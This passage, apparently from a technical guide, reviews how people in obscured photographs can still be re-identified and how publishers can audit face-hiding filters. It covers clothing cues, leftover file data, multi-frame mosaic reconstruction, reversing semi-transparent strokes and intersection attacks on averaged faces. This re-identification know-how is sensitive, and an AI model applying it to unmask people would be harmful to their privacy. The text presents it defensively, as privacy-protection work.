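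Ordinary matchers do far worse here than people, because their training concentrates on the part of the face that the patch covers. In Cho and colleagues' test, replacing the four main features lowered the match rate to about one in three, and nearly doubling the covered area barely lowered it further. It is uncertain how much of that third is due to the visible skin and outline. A generator that fills a gap with an average-looking face of the right age and colouring may sometimes produce a chance match if the matcher's threshold is low.

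A patch of this size also leaves the ears and jaw exposed in many portraits. An observer with a few candidates can compare an ear or a scar on the neck by eye, and may identify the person even when a face matcher finds no match.

### Body, clothing and companions

A patch over the whole head still leaves a person's build, posture and clothes visible. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) measured how well software could identify people from these cues. The study used a public collection of about 40,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and tested the software on roughly 600 people. The software had about ten photographs labelled with each person's name and had to identify the same people in other pictures.

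The system first looked at each picture alone. It extracted features from the head, the body and the scene, and a classifier scored every name on the list. It then compared people within the same photo album, to find pictures that probably showed the same person. If $X_i$ is the $i$-th appearance of a person and $Y_i$ the name the system gives it, the system chose the names that maximised

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i}\phi(Y_i \mid X_i) + \frac{\alpha}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)} \mathbf{1}[Y_i = Y_j]\;\psi(X_i, X_j)$$

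Here $\phi$ measures how well a name fits one appearance, and $\psi$ measures how likely two appearances are to show the same person. The second sum counts a pair only if both appearances receive the same name. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of appearances and pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the comparisons. Because of the second sum, the name given to a clear picture can also be assigned to an obscured picture that seems to show the same person.

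| Heads | Named photographs from the same event | Named photographs from another day |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |

Blacking out every head lowered the recognition rate by only 15 percentage points when the named photographs came from the same event, because people were wearing the same clothes. When they came from another day, the rate fell by more than half, though it was still 12 times the rate expected from guessing. In preliminary tests, the classifier alone identified 57% of blacked-out people from the same event with little more than one named photograph of each.

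Blacking out a person's head in one picture gave little protection when other pictures in the same album showed it uncovered. In the preliminary tests with pictures from different days, the classifier alone named about 15% of people whose head was blacked out in a single picture. Comparing that picture with the uncovered ones raised this to 39%.

The system always chose from a fixed list, which makes it look more accurate. However, its neural networks date from 2012 and it did not use captions, locations or the time of each picture, so Oh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the loss of privacy.

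Systems that match pedestrians across security cameras show the same dependence on clothing. For *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) blurred the faces in five datasets of pedestrian pictures and had six systems find the same pedestrian in pictures from other cameras. The systems' average rank-1 rate fell from 66.69% to 65.45%, and retraining on blurred pictures raised it to 66.25%. For the best system on one dataset, blacking out the faces lowered the rate from 95.5% to 94.6%.

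Dietlmeier and colleagues conclude that researchers can safely anonymise such datasets by blurring faces, since the pictures stay useful for developing tracking systems. The same results also mean that covering people's faces hardly hinders anyone who wants to follow them from camera to camera. Following someone is a different task from naming them, and the faces in these pictures were tiny even before they were covered. But an observer can learn who someone is if just one camera along the route records a clear face, or if the person opens one door with a staff card.

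Companions and surroundings can lead more directly to a name. If one person in a group picture is recognisable, their friends become candidates for the others. A shop sign can show the town, and a lanyard may show the employer. Reading such clues once took patience and local knowledge. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can now transcribe a badge, identify a uniform or suggest where a street is, so an observer can work through many pictures quickly. The models can also give wrong answers that sound certain, and a plausible but wrong location can lead the observer to identify the wrong person.

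### An uncovered copy of the same photograph

Sometimes an observer does not need face recognition, because the original photograph is online. If a portrait measures 1,200 by 1,600 pixels and the patch over the face measures 400 by 500, the patch covers about 10% of the picture and the rest is identical to the original. An image search engine that compares whole pictures can match details such as the curtains, the shirt and the camera angle, and return the copy that shows the face.

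Publishers often cause this themselves by taking the picture from the person's own social media page and then covering the face. In medicine, a patient may agree to an uncovered portrait in a specialist journal, and the hospital may later use the same photograph, with a patch added, in a press release. *Open Availability of Patient Medical Photographs in Google Images Search Results* looked for 605 clinical photographs from 94 articles on transgender patients. An ordinary image search found 123 of them, or 20.3%, and the odds were almost three times as high for articles that were free to read online. Many of those photographs probably showed no face, so the study measures how often journal pictures appear in image searches, not how many patients a searcher could name.

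The journal copy may not name the person either, but it gives the observer a clear face to use as a new query. All the results for ordinary matchers on good photographs then apply.

### Data left in the file

An image file can still contain a face that an opaque patch hides on the screen. Many cameras store a small preview inside each photograph, often 160 pixels wide, and some editing programs change the main picture but leave the old preview unaltered. A face that spans a third of that preview's width is about 53 pixels wide. A matcher performed nearly as well on police photographs shrunk to 37 by 37 pixels as on the originals, so such a preview can make the patch useless.

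Other files still contain what the user covered or cropped. A black rectangle drawn over a photograph in a slide or PDF is usually a separate object that a reader can move aside, and the same can be true in image formats with layers. In 2023, security researchers found that the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones saved cropped pictures over the original file without deleting the original data left at the end, so anyone who received the file could recover part of what the user had cut off.

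Marker tools on phones cause a subtler failure, because many of them draw slightly transparent lines. A black stroke with opacity $a$ turns a pixel of brightness $x$ into

$$y = (1-a)\,x$$

This is the formula for the patch with $a$ in place of $m$. With an opacity of 90%, the 256 levels of brightness shrink to about 26. The area looks black, but anyone can multiply every value by ten and see a slightly coarse picture of the face. A second stroke leaves at most four levels, which may still be enough to identify someone, since early matchers could already identify people in pictures reduced to pure black and white. Compression may destroy some of these faint differences when a website saves the picture again, but a publisher cannot count on it.

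### Combining video frames

A mosaic reveals more about a moving face than about a face in a photograph. When the face moves by a few pixels and the grid stays in place, each block averages a slightly different part of the face.

A row of three pixels shows how this helps. Suppose their brightness is 100, 200 and 60, the background is black (0), and each block is two pixels wide. In the first frame the blocks contain 0 and 100, then 200 and 60, so the mosaic shows their averages, 50 and 130. An observer who knows the background is black can work out the 100, but any two numbers that add up to 260 would explain the other block. In the next frame the face has moved one pixel to the left. The blocks now contain 100 and 200, then 60 and 0, so the mosaic shows 150 and 30. Since the first pixel is 100, the second must be 200 and the third 60.

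Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna applied this idea to pixelated video of faces in *Getting the Face Behind the Squares* (2011) and reconstructed pictures clearer than any single frame. Phone cameras do something similar when they merge a burst of slightly shifted frames into one sharper photograph.

Recovering a face from real footage is harder than recovering three pixels. The observer has to estimate the movement to within a fraction of a block while the person blinks, talks and turns. Rounding and video compression add errors, which grow as the calculation carries them from pixel to pixel. Some detail stays hidden in every frame, because stripes exactly half a block wide average to the same grey wherever the grid falls. If the software moves the grid with the face, successive frames repeat nearly the same averages and add little information.

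A solid patch has no such weakness, since a thousand frames of black contain no more than one. In video it fails when the software loses the face. Dietlmeier and colleagues estimated that their detector missed about 10% of the faces in several of their datasets. Even with a miss rate of 1%, the chance that a ten-second clip with 25 frames a second contains no uncovered frame is

$$0.99^{250} \approx 0.08$$

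if the misses are independent. In practice they cluster, for instance when somebody turns their head, so more clips will escape entirely and others will expose the face for half a second at a time. One clear frame is all a matcher needs.

### A perfect patch that fails

Mahloujifar and colleagues mention a footballer whose face is hidden but who can still be identified by their kit and number. They exclude such cases from their study.

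Suppose a physiotherapy clinic in a city of 500,000 people publishes a portrait of a patient with a bandaged knee. An opaque black patch covers the whole head, including the hair and ears. The clinic saved the image as a flattened file with no preview or editing history, and no other copy of the photograph exists. The portrait passes all three tests because an ordinary matcher finds no face, a retrained matcher receives the same black rectangle for everybody, and a generator can only invent a face.

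The patient is wearing a football shirt with the number 7. The colours belong to a local club with four teams of 18 players, which narrows the candidates from 500,000 people to 72. Each team has one number 7, which leaves four. The shirt also has a sponsor's name that only the women's first team wears, which leaves one, and the club's website lists that team's players by number. If players swap shirts in one match out of ten, the listed name has about a 90% chance of being right. A match report of her leaving the pitch with a knee injury removes most of the remaining doubt.

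If the number were covered as well, a visible sponsor's name would still narrow the patient down to 18 players. If the club reported two knee injuries that season, an observer would have an even chance of naming the patient. The clinic only needed to show the knee, so it could have cropped the picture to the bandage, which would have removed the head, the number and the colours.

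## Running the tests and reading the results

An audit of obscured portraits starts with a person looking for clues that a face matcher would miss: clothes, badges, companions and other copies of the picture. The three software tests then measure how much of the face an observer could still use.

The tester has to know who is in each portrait to tell right matches from wrong ones. The subjects can be volunteers who have agreed to both being photographed and face matching, or people in a research dataset whose licence allows such tests. Embeddings can identify people too, so the tester should delete the volunteers' embeddings along with their photographs when the audit ends.

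### Setting the standard

Before running any test, the publisher should write down which observer the filter must defeat, what gallery that observer would have, and the highest acceptable rate of re-identification. Anyone who chooses these after seeing the results can make almost any filter pass. For the warehouse witness, the standard might be that no matcher identifies them more often than a one-in-30 guess would.

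The acceptable rate determines how many people the audit needs. To show that a filter exposes fewer than 1% of people, the audit needs about 300 subjects, even if the matchers identify none of them. Suppose a clinic plans to publish 50 pixelated portraits, adopts the 1% limit and recruits 300 volunteers.

### Photographs of the subjects and of other people

The clinic photographs each volunteer as it would photograph a patient. It also collects at least three clear photographs of them from other days and places, because an observer would usually search a gallery of such pictures. *FairDeFace* distinguishes an attacker who has the original of the obscured picture from one who has a different photograph of the same person.

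The clinic then adds 10,000 distractors, which are clear photographs of people who are not in the audit. This makes the gallery large enough to show how the matcher might perform in a wider search. The distractors should resemble the volunteers in age, sex and skin tone, or a matcher could rule most of them out without using finer detail. They also need the same cropping, resizing and compression as the volunteers' clear photographs. Otherwise a matcher may separate the two sets by picture quality, which would make the gallery effectively much smaller.

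Public datasets save the work of recruiting volunteers, and some are balanced between demographic groups. According to *FairDeFace*, Balanced Faces in the Wild has 25 pictures each of 800 people, divided equally among eight combinations of sex and ethnicity, but the pictures are relatively low quality. DemogPairs has better pictures, 18 each of 600 people, but no Indian faces. Public datasets also often contain celebrities, whose photographs a matcher's developers may have used to train it.

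### Filtering, matching and scoring

The clinic should run each portrait through its whole publishing process, including resizing and compression, and test the file that a reader would download. It should also count the blocks across each face, because blocks of a fixed pixel size protect larger faces less.

Two control runs can reveal a faulty test. In the first, the clinic leaves the portraits clear. If the matchers fail to identify most of them, the photographs have wrong labels or the software is not working, and a low identification rate on obscured portraits would be meaningless. In the second, the clinic replaces each whole picture with flat grey, which should reduce the matchers to guessing. If they do better than chance, something other than the pictures is revealing identities, perhaps the order of the files.

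The clinic then runs the three tests: trying several ordinary matchers, trying matchers retrained on other people's faces with the same filter applied, and restoring the images before matching them. When the detector misses a face, somebody marks it by hand.

Trying many tools and reporting the best result can exaggerate the danger. If ten tools guessed independently and at random among 30 candidates, at least one would name the right person 29% of the time. The clinic can avoid this by choosing the strongest version of each attack on a separate group of people and running only that version on the 300 volunteers.

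The clinic sets the threshold by comparing the obscured portraits with the distractors. The 300 portraits and 10,000 distractors give three million comparisons between different people. For a false match rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is the score that 3,000 of those comparisons reach. A threshold taken from clear photographs could make the filter look safer than it is, because the right person may score below it but still far above every stranger.

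The main result is the share of volunteers whose clear photographs reach the threshold. The report should also give the rank-1 rate, the share of volunteers whose clear photographs appear in the first 50 results, the gallery size, and how many portraits were tried, how many were detected automatically and how many were marked by hand. If the clinic keeps the raw scores without names, others can later calculate different measures without seeing the photographs.

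### The case for testing the worst case

*A False Sense of Privacy* makes the most systematic argument for using demanding tests. Hanisch and colleagues found that researchers had taken their matchers, datasets and test designs from face recognition without asking whether these suited anonymisation. Poor photographs and large galleries make it harder for a matcher to identify people, so an anonymisation filter passes the test more easily.

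They recommended training matchers on anonymised data, using several kinds of matcher, and testing on a smaller group of people who are easier to tell apart. Their experiments covered ten ways of hiding a face.

Retraining ArcFace on obscured faces rather than clear ones raised its accuracy for eight of the ten anonymisation methods and made almost no difference for k-Same. For CIAGAN, which replaces each face with a generated one, the matcher did best when trained on clear photographs. Hanisch and colleagues suggest that the replaced faces made it harder for the network to learn useful features. Auditors should therefore keep a version trained on clear faces for comparison.

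A parallel experiment with recordings of 57 people walking gave a starker result. Systems trained on clear recordings did no better than guessing against any anonymisation method, so a test using only those systems would have passed every method. Systems trained on anonymised recordings identified people at rates well above chance for most of the methods.

No system did best against every treatment, so Hanisch and colleagues consider several systems with different designs the minimum for a reliable test.

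To test the effect of a shorter list, they started with 1,000 people and repeatedly removed a random half until three remained. Accuracy rose for every treatment, and for most it rose by more than the better odds of guessing could explain.

They then selected people deliberately, choosing either those whom a matcher had identified most often from obscured pictures or those whose average embeddings lay farthest apart. For lists of 15 to 500 people, both methods raised average accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the best random selection. Against k-Same, the most protective treatment, selecting the three most identifiable people raised accuracy from around 60% to 90%, compared with 33% for guessing.

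Selecting the people a matcher identified most often also selects some who were identified by luck. An auditor can limit the effect of luck by using one set of obscured pictures to choose people and another to measure accuracy. The experiments cannot be used to rank the ten treatments, because Hanisch and colleagues deliberately set each filter's strength so that accuracy started low. In *SEBA*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) turned the approach into a software framework that other researchers can use.

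### A black mask that seems to fail

A matcher should do very badly on faces behind a solid black mask, but Wei and colleagues' toolbox results for Labeled Faces in the Wild seem to contradict this.

| Matcher | Verification accuracy | True pairs accepted at a 0.1% false match rate | Faces counted as protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 83.33% | 42.86% | 57.14% |
| CosFace | 83.33% | 57.14% | 35.71% |
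| AdaFace | 83.33% | 28.57% | 57.14% |

ArcFace's 43% rate on black rectangles may not mean that it recognised 43% of people, because the decimals in the results don't all fit the standard test for this dataset. That test has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person. Each pair changes the rate by a thirtieth of a percentage point, so a rate rounded to two decimals must end in 0, 3 or 7. The rates for clear faces (98.37%, 98.33% and 98.40%) fit this pattern, but rates of 42.86%, 57.14% and 35.71% are impossible with 3,000 pairs.

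They match 6, 8 and 5 out of 14, and 28.57% is 4 out of 14. A test with a larger multiple of 14 pairs could also produce these figures, but rarely would. With 28 pairs, for example, all six rates in the last two columns would be whole fourteenths only about once in 64 times, if they were independent. The accuracy of 83.33% is five-sixths, which could be 20 correct answers out of 24.

As with the coarse mosaics, the most likely explanation is that the benchmark scored only the few pictures in which the detector found a face. This is an inference, because Wei and colleagues do not state alongside these results how many pairs they scored or how they treated undetected faces. Counting the pairs that the code scores would settle it.

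If ArcFace did accept 6 of 14 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 18% to 71% because of chance alone. The pairs in which faces were detected may also be unusual, for example if a badly placed mask left part of the face visible. Dividing by all 3,000 pairs instead would give 0.2%, but this counts every undetected face as safe. A dozen or so pairs of strangers are also too few to measure a false match rate of 0.1%, since a single false match would put the measured rate far above that.

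The black-mask results on AgeDB can mislead in a different way. Nearly all pairs seem to have been scored, and the matchers accepted only 0.30% to 0.63% of true pairs, as one would expect from black rectangles. Yet the toolbox counted only 0.03% to 9.94% of the faces as protected, meaning the rest scored above the recognition threshold.

Both results are possible if the threshold was so low that most strangers also passed it. Verification accuracy was between 56% and 59%. If accuracy was measured on equal numbers of true and false pairs, at the same threshold as the protection rate, the matchers accepted 75% to 88% of strangers. The protection rate made the mask look useless even though the matchers could hardly tell anyone apart. An audit should therefore report matches at a fixed false match rate.

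*FairDeFace* measures two kinds of detection failure separately. The passing rate is the share of pictures for which the anonymising software produces an obscured face, and the detection rate is how often a detector then finds a face in the result. A low passing rate is the more serious problem, because a publisher who relies on automatic software might publish the faces it failed to obscure.

### Comparing a portrait with its own original

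Using the same photograph as query and gallery image makes a filter look weaker than it is against most observers. The pose, lighting and expression are identical, so the filter is the only difference between the two images. If this error has occurred, every true pair in the control run with clear portraits will have a similarity score of 1.

Published descriptions can leave it unclear whether a test compared each filtered face with the same photograph or a different one. Wei and colleagues define verification accuracy as the rate at which de-identified faces match their "originals", which could mean either. Their test must have compared different photographs, because ArcFace accepted only 98.37% of true pairs when neither picture had a filter, and it would have accepted every pair of identical pictures.

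Photographs from the same session cause a milder version of the problem. The clinic can detect it by comparing match rates for gallery photographs taken on the same day as the portrait with rates for those taken on other days. If the original portrait is already online, testing against it is realistic, but the clinic should report that result separately.

### Testing on people the software already knows

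Testing a classifier on people it was trained on measures only what an observer with a list of names could do. To measure the risk to strangers, the auditor must keep all photographs of the people in the test out of the training data.

A re-identification rate can depend heavily on who is counted in the denominator. Tekli and colleagues blurred the faces of 854 people and trained classifiers to recognise different numbers of them. A classifier trained on 100 people re-identified 81, and one trained on all 854 re-identified 692. Each re-identified 81% of the people it was trained on, but the first re-identified only 9.5% of everyone in the test because it could not identify the other 754.

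The 81% figure applies to the warehouse witness, who is on the observers' list. Neither figure applies to a bystander who is not on any list.

Having the same people in the training and test data can matter less for restoration. When Tekli and colleagues added ten pairs of clear and blurred pictures of each known person to their restoration network's training data, the restored faces came no closer to the originals. Revelio, however, did worse on people outside its training set. An auditor can check for this effect by retraining the software without some of the people and seeing whether its results for them get worse.

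### Galleries of the wrong size

A filter looks stronger when the gallery is larger. Testing against a million people would therefore overstate how well it protects a witness with 30 colleagues, while testing against only 30 would understate how well it protects a bystander in a street scene. The clinic should run the same queries against galleries of several sizes, such as 30, 1,000 and 10,000 people.

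If the rank-1 rate falls steeply as the gallery grows, most portraits retain only enough information to identify someone from a short list of candidates. If the rate falls and then levels off, some people probably remain distinctive enough to be identified in a much larger gallery.

For small galleries, the clinic should average results over many random selections of people, because a single gallery of 30 could happen to contain several lookalikes or none. Hanisch and colleagues used ten selections for each gallery size and found that results varied more as the galleries became smaller.

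### Averages that hide people

An audit can count pictures or people, and the results may differ widely. Tekli and colleagues tested five blurred pictures of each person and counted the person as re-identified if the classifier named at least two correctly. If every picture had the same chance $p$ of being named correctly, the share of people re-identified would be

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is about 81%, the rate they reported. The same classifier would be right on half of the pictures and would name 97% of people correctly at least once. The true figures will differ because real pictures vary in difficulty. A report that gives only one of these three rates can be misleading. For a patient with five published portraits, a single correct match may be enough to cause harm.

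A low average identification rate can also hide the fact that some people are identified in every picture. Suppose an audit has ten obscured portraits of each of 200 people, and the matcher identifies 20 of the 2,000 pictures. The average is 1%, but the 20 pictures could show 20 different people, or the same two people ten times each, in which case obscuring the portraits gave those two no protection. A list of results by person, with names removed, would show which of these happened.

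A publisher has to test a filter on each demographic group. *FairDeFace* reports more than 500 experiments with seven ways of hiding faces. Some methods failed to produce an obscured face for a significant number of photographs, especially those of Asian women and Black men. The groups that a method protected badly were not simply those that matchers recognised best, so the publisher cannot work out from a matcher's known error rates which people a filter will expose.

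Small groups give weak evidence. If an audit includes 25 older women and the matchers identify none, the true identification rate for older women could still be about 11%. An auditor who checks many groups should also expect one to look worse than the rest by chance, and should repeat the test on new people from that group before drawing conclusions.

### Image similarity is not privacy

Some evaluations measure how much a filter changes the picture instead of whether anyone can identify the person. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixel values of two pictures are closer. Another is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. A low score on either can make a filter look protective even if the changes do not affect the features a matcher uses.

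PSNR can be a very poor guide to how well a method hides identity, as two methods in Wei and colleagues' toolbox show. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, AMT-GAN, which adds generated make-up, had a PSNR of 25.73, and k-Same with groups of ten had 26.28, so by this measure AMT-GAN changed the pictures slightly more. Yet ArcFace accepted 82.70% of true pairs after AMT-GAN and only 3.47% after k-Same.

Different measures can also produce different winners. Tekli and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur, a motion blur, pixelation and scattered black pixels to 370 celebrity portraits, then restored the faces with neural networks. They measured how closely the restored faces resembled the originals:

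| Measure | Treatment that appeared safest |
|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Motion blur |
| Distance between face embeddings | Scattered black pixels |
| Confidence of a celebrity classifier | Gaussian blur |

In the first experiment, Gaussian blur ranked as the most protective treatment, judged by the confidence of a classifier trained on clear faces. From images with the same blur, a classifier trained on blurred faces later re-identified 81% of the people it had been trained to recognise. Even a measure based on identity can therefore overstate how well a treatment protects people if the attack used is weak.

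The results also depended on whether the pictures were measured before or after restoration. Before restoration, scattered black pixels looked safest by all three measures because they disrupted every comparison. Filling them in removed much of that advantage. Similarity scores are still useful for judging how well a picture has kept its quality or whether a restoration network is improving, but a publisher needs match rates to judge whether the person is hidden.

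Published privacy scores are hard to compare because studies measure privacy in different ways. Wei and colleagues survey 112 methods, with measures that include subjective judgement, rank-1 accuracy, AUC and the rate of successful attacks. They conclude that the field needs standard benchmarks.

### What no matches can prove

A matcher that identifies nobody in a sample may still identify somebody in the next one. Suppose the true re-identification rate is $p$ and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no matches in $n$ tests is

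$$(1-p)^n$$

When an audit finds no matches, the usual upper limit on the true match rate is the value of $p$ at which the chance of finding none is 5%. For 97 tests, that is about 3.0%. If the true rate were higher, an audit of that size would find at least one match more than 95% of the time. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit.

| Independent tests with no matches | Highest rate still plausible |
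|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 97 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The clinic's 300 volunteers are therefore just enough to support its 1% limit, provided the matchers identify none of them. If the matchers identified one, the clinic would need about 470 people to support the same limit. For a 0.1% limit, it would need about 3,000 people with no matches, or about 4,700 with one.

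A batch can still expose patients when the audit meets the limit. If the true rate were exactly 1%, about 40% of the clinic's 50-portrait batches would expose at least one patient. The calculation also covers only the attacks in the audit, and testing more portraits with a weak matcher does not show how many a stronger one would identify.

Guessing among 30 candidates would give the clinic about three correct matches in 97 tests, and seven or more in about one audit in 20. Three correct matches would therefore be no evidence against the filter, but ten would be strong evidence. In a gallery of 10,000, guessing would be very unlikely to put even one correct match first.

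### How certain a high rate is

A high match rate has a margin of error too. For Revelio, which identified 93 of 97 heavily blurred portraits, the range of roughly 90% to 98% is a Wilson interval, a method suited to rates so close to 100%. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ the number of tests, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

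If researchers repeated the experiment many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The formula assumes that the portraits are independent, but the 97 portraits showed only 50 people. Someone with a distinctive face may be easy to identify in every picture, so a second portrait of that person adds less information than a portrait of somebody new. With an average of $m$ pictures per person, a common approximation for the number of independent tests is

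$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person. It is 0 if the same person's pictures give results as independent as those of different people, and 1 if they always give the same result. For the 97 portraits, $m$ is 1.94. In the worst case, $\rho = 1$, the portraits are equivalent to only 50 independent tests, and the interval widens to about 86% to 99%.

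The correction matters more when an audit finds no matches. With 97 portraits of 50 people and $\rho = 1$, it raises the highest plausible rate from 3.0% to 5.8%. Similarly, 3,000 portraits of 100 people may be worth only 100 tests, far too few to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The clinic will therefore usually learn more by recruiting another volunteer than by photographing the same one again.

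## Choosing a treatment that hides the face

An audit can show that a treatment fails against today's matchers, but not how it will perform against later ones. A few treatments have a guarantee that better software cannot weaken, though some of these cover much less than a publisher might assume.

| Treatment | What remains of the face | Guarantee | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
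| Solid fill over the whole head | Nothing | The covered area reveals nothing to any software | Everything outside the patch | Looks harsh, hides expression |
| One average colour | Overall tone | None | Short lists of people with different skin tones | Nearly the same as solid fill |
| Coarse mosaic with added noise (DP-Pix) | A noisy mosaic | Limits what a set number of pixels reveal | Retrained matchers, if the noise is weak | Hides expression, looks rough |
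| Averaging several people (k-Same) | A blend of k faces | At most 1 in k, if each person appears once | A second photograph of the same person | Needs a batch of portraits |
| Synthetic replacement face | Depends on what the generator received | Usually none | Networks trained to reverse the change | Invents details |
| Near-invisible cloak | Almost everything | None | Human viewers and most matchers | Hardly any visible change |

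### Solid fill and one average colour

For solid fill, the publisher covers the whole head, including the hair and ears, with a patch of the same colour and shape for everyone. The patch therefore cannot change an observer's estimate of who is underneath. If each of 30 workers was equally likely to be the witness before the observer saw the patch, each still is afterwards. Newton and colleagues regarded blacking out faces as a complete but trivial solution, because it removes every facial detail.

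They also described a less severe treatment that gives the same protection, in which everyone in a set gets the same average face. A publisher could do this with one stock face, drawn by an artist or averaged from unrelated people. The picture would still show a human face, but adjusting that face to match each person's expression or skin tone would put back some information about them.

Filling the area with the face's own average colour is slightly weaker than using a fixed colour, because the average can show skin tone, which may rule out some people on a short list. A fixed colour takes no extra work.

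Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how such treatments affect pictures used to train computer vision. They treated the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and trained a standard network to name each photograph's category. They also trained a network to map the pixels of a person to points on the body.

| Treatment of faces | ImageNet accuracy | Body-mapping score |
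|---|---|---|
| None | 75.85% | 63.5 |
| One average colour | 75.36% | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix, 4 by 4 blocks | 75.33% | 61.4 |
| Black square | 75.09% | 61.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98% | 61.7 |

Filling each face with one colour lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about half a percentage point, less than blurring did. Differences this small may be due to chance. In a third experiment, a model trained on pictures with blurred faces recognised traffic signs 3.5 points better than one trained on clear faces, and the blurring is unlikely to explain that gain. Black squares lowered body-mapping scores by 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for blur. People who build object-recognition datasets therefore have little reason to prefer blur to solid fill.

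### What DP-Pix guarantees

DP-Pix adds random noise to each block of a mosaic. This provides a form of differential privacy, which limits how much a randomised output can depend on a small part of the input. Fan designed the original version in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (2018), and *Differential Privacy for Image Publication* (2019) introduced the name.

Call two pictures neighbours if they have the same size and differ in at most $m$ pixels. For any neighbours $I_1$ and $I_2$ and any possible result $y$, the treatment $A$ satisfies

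$$\Pr[A(I_1)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(I_2)=y]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the published picture can change the odds between two neighbouring originals by a factor of at most 1.65. To achieve this with blocks $b$ pixels wide, the software adds noise with an average size, in brightness levels, of

$$\frac{255\,m}{b^2\,\varepsilon}$$

The guarantee covers changes to at most $m$ pixels, far fewer than usually differ between portraits of two people. Fan's default was $m = 16$, but the portraits in one of the tests had 10,304 pixels, about 120 of them around the eyes. If two portraits differ only around the eyes, the factor can reach 43 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If they differ everywhere, as portraits of two people usually do, the limit is a number 140 digits long, so the guarantee gives no practical protection. Covering the whole portrait at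 the same $\varepsilon$ with 16-pixel blocks would require noise averaging about 20,500 brightness levels in a picture that has only 256, which would turn it into random black and white blocks.

Noise can hinder a matcher even without a useful guarantee. Using 16-pixel blocks, Fan trained a network on noisy mosaics of the 40 people in the AT&T database and tested it on 80 other pictures of them.

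| Epsilon | Average noise, in brightness levels | Right person first |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 96.25% |
| 1 | 16 | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 43.75% |
| 0.3 | 53 | 18.75% |
| 0.1 | 159 | 3.75% |

The network identified only three of 80 pictures (3.75%) under the strongest noise, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. But with so few pictures, a true rate of 10% would still be plausible. The network was also a simple design from 2016.

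Publishing several noisy versions of the same portrait weakens the protection, because an observer can average them to reduce the noise. Their $\varepsilon$ values add up, so ten versions at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ have the same formal limit as one at $\varepsilon = 1$. A publisher should therefore create one noisy copy and reuse it.

Mahloujifar and colleagues added much weaker noise, averaging about 8 brightness levels, to a 4 by 4 mosaic. For a classifier trained on images treated the same way, the noise lowered accuracy only from 83.5% to 80.9% on handwritten digits and from 55.1% to 49.2% on house numbers. They recommend DP-Pix as a compromise for datasets, but did not test whether it hides faces from a matcher. Earlier networks identified about a third of 530 people from even coarser mosaics without noise, so this setting is a poor choice for anyone in danger.

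Researchers are still trying to make such noise less destructive. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* lists keeping useful detail and running in real time among the remaining problems. In *LDP-Slicing*, Cao, Li and He attribute much of the damage to adding noise directly to pixel values, so they randomise the binary digits that make up each value instead. Their method is meant for machine learning rather than portraits that people will look at.

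### How a second photograph breaks k-Same

k-Same limits correct recognition to 1 in $k$ only if each person appears once in the set.

Suppose a clinic publishes averaged portraits in groups of three. In spring, Anna's face goes into an average with Beth's and Carla's. In autumn, the clinic publishes a new photograph of Anna, this time averaged with Dora and Emma. An observer works out who contributed to each average and knows from the case history that both portraits show the same patient. Only one name fits both:

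$$\{\text{Anna, Beth, Carla}\} \cap \{\text{Anna, Dora, Emma}\} = \{\text{Anna}\}$$

Each portrait alone gave the observer a one-in-three chance of identifying her, but together they identify her with certainty. Croft, Sack and Shi (2021), in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, call this an intersection attack. They point out that it can happen even if no publisher makes a mistake, for example when someone uploads one photograph to two sites that each form their own groups.

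Larger groups may not help much. If a publisher draws groups of ten at random from 1,000 people, the expected number of other people who share both of Anna's groups is only $9 \times 9 / 999 \approx 0.08$. Real groups overlap more because the software puts similar faces together. The publisher can prevent the attack by assigning each person to a permanent group and always publishing its members together, but this requires knowing who is in every photograph.

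An observer can also use outside knowledge to rule out members of a group. If the observer knows that Beth was abroad when the clinic took the picture, two candidates remain instead of three. Newton and colleagues limited their guarantee to information in the face itself, so it does not cover such clues.

Croft and colleagues proposed adding noise to the list of numbers from which a generator draws a face. If $d$ is the average difference between two people's lists, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the published face can change the odds between them by a factor of at most

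$$e^{\varepsilon d}$$

This limit is based on differences between whole faces instead of a few pixels. It needs no group, and a second photograph weakens it by a known amount. For the warehouse witness, suppose that $\varepsilon = 5$ and no two of the 30 workers differ by more than 0.2. The factor is then at most 2.7, so the face could raise the probability that any given worker is the witness from 3% to at most about 9%.

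However, a meaningful guarantee can require so much noise that the likeness is lost. With a list of 100 numbers, the average noise on each would have to be 20 times that number's full range, and the generated face would be almost unrelated to the witness's. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the range would keep a likeness, but $\varepsilon$ would rise to 1,000 and the limit would be meaningless. Croft and colleagues report that in experiments their method resisted retrained matchers and was about as useful as k-Same, but a large $\varepsilon$ would not guarantee that resistance.

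### Protection and expression in one benchmark

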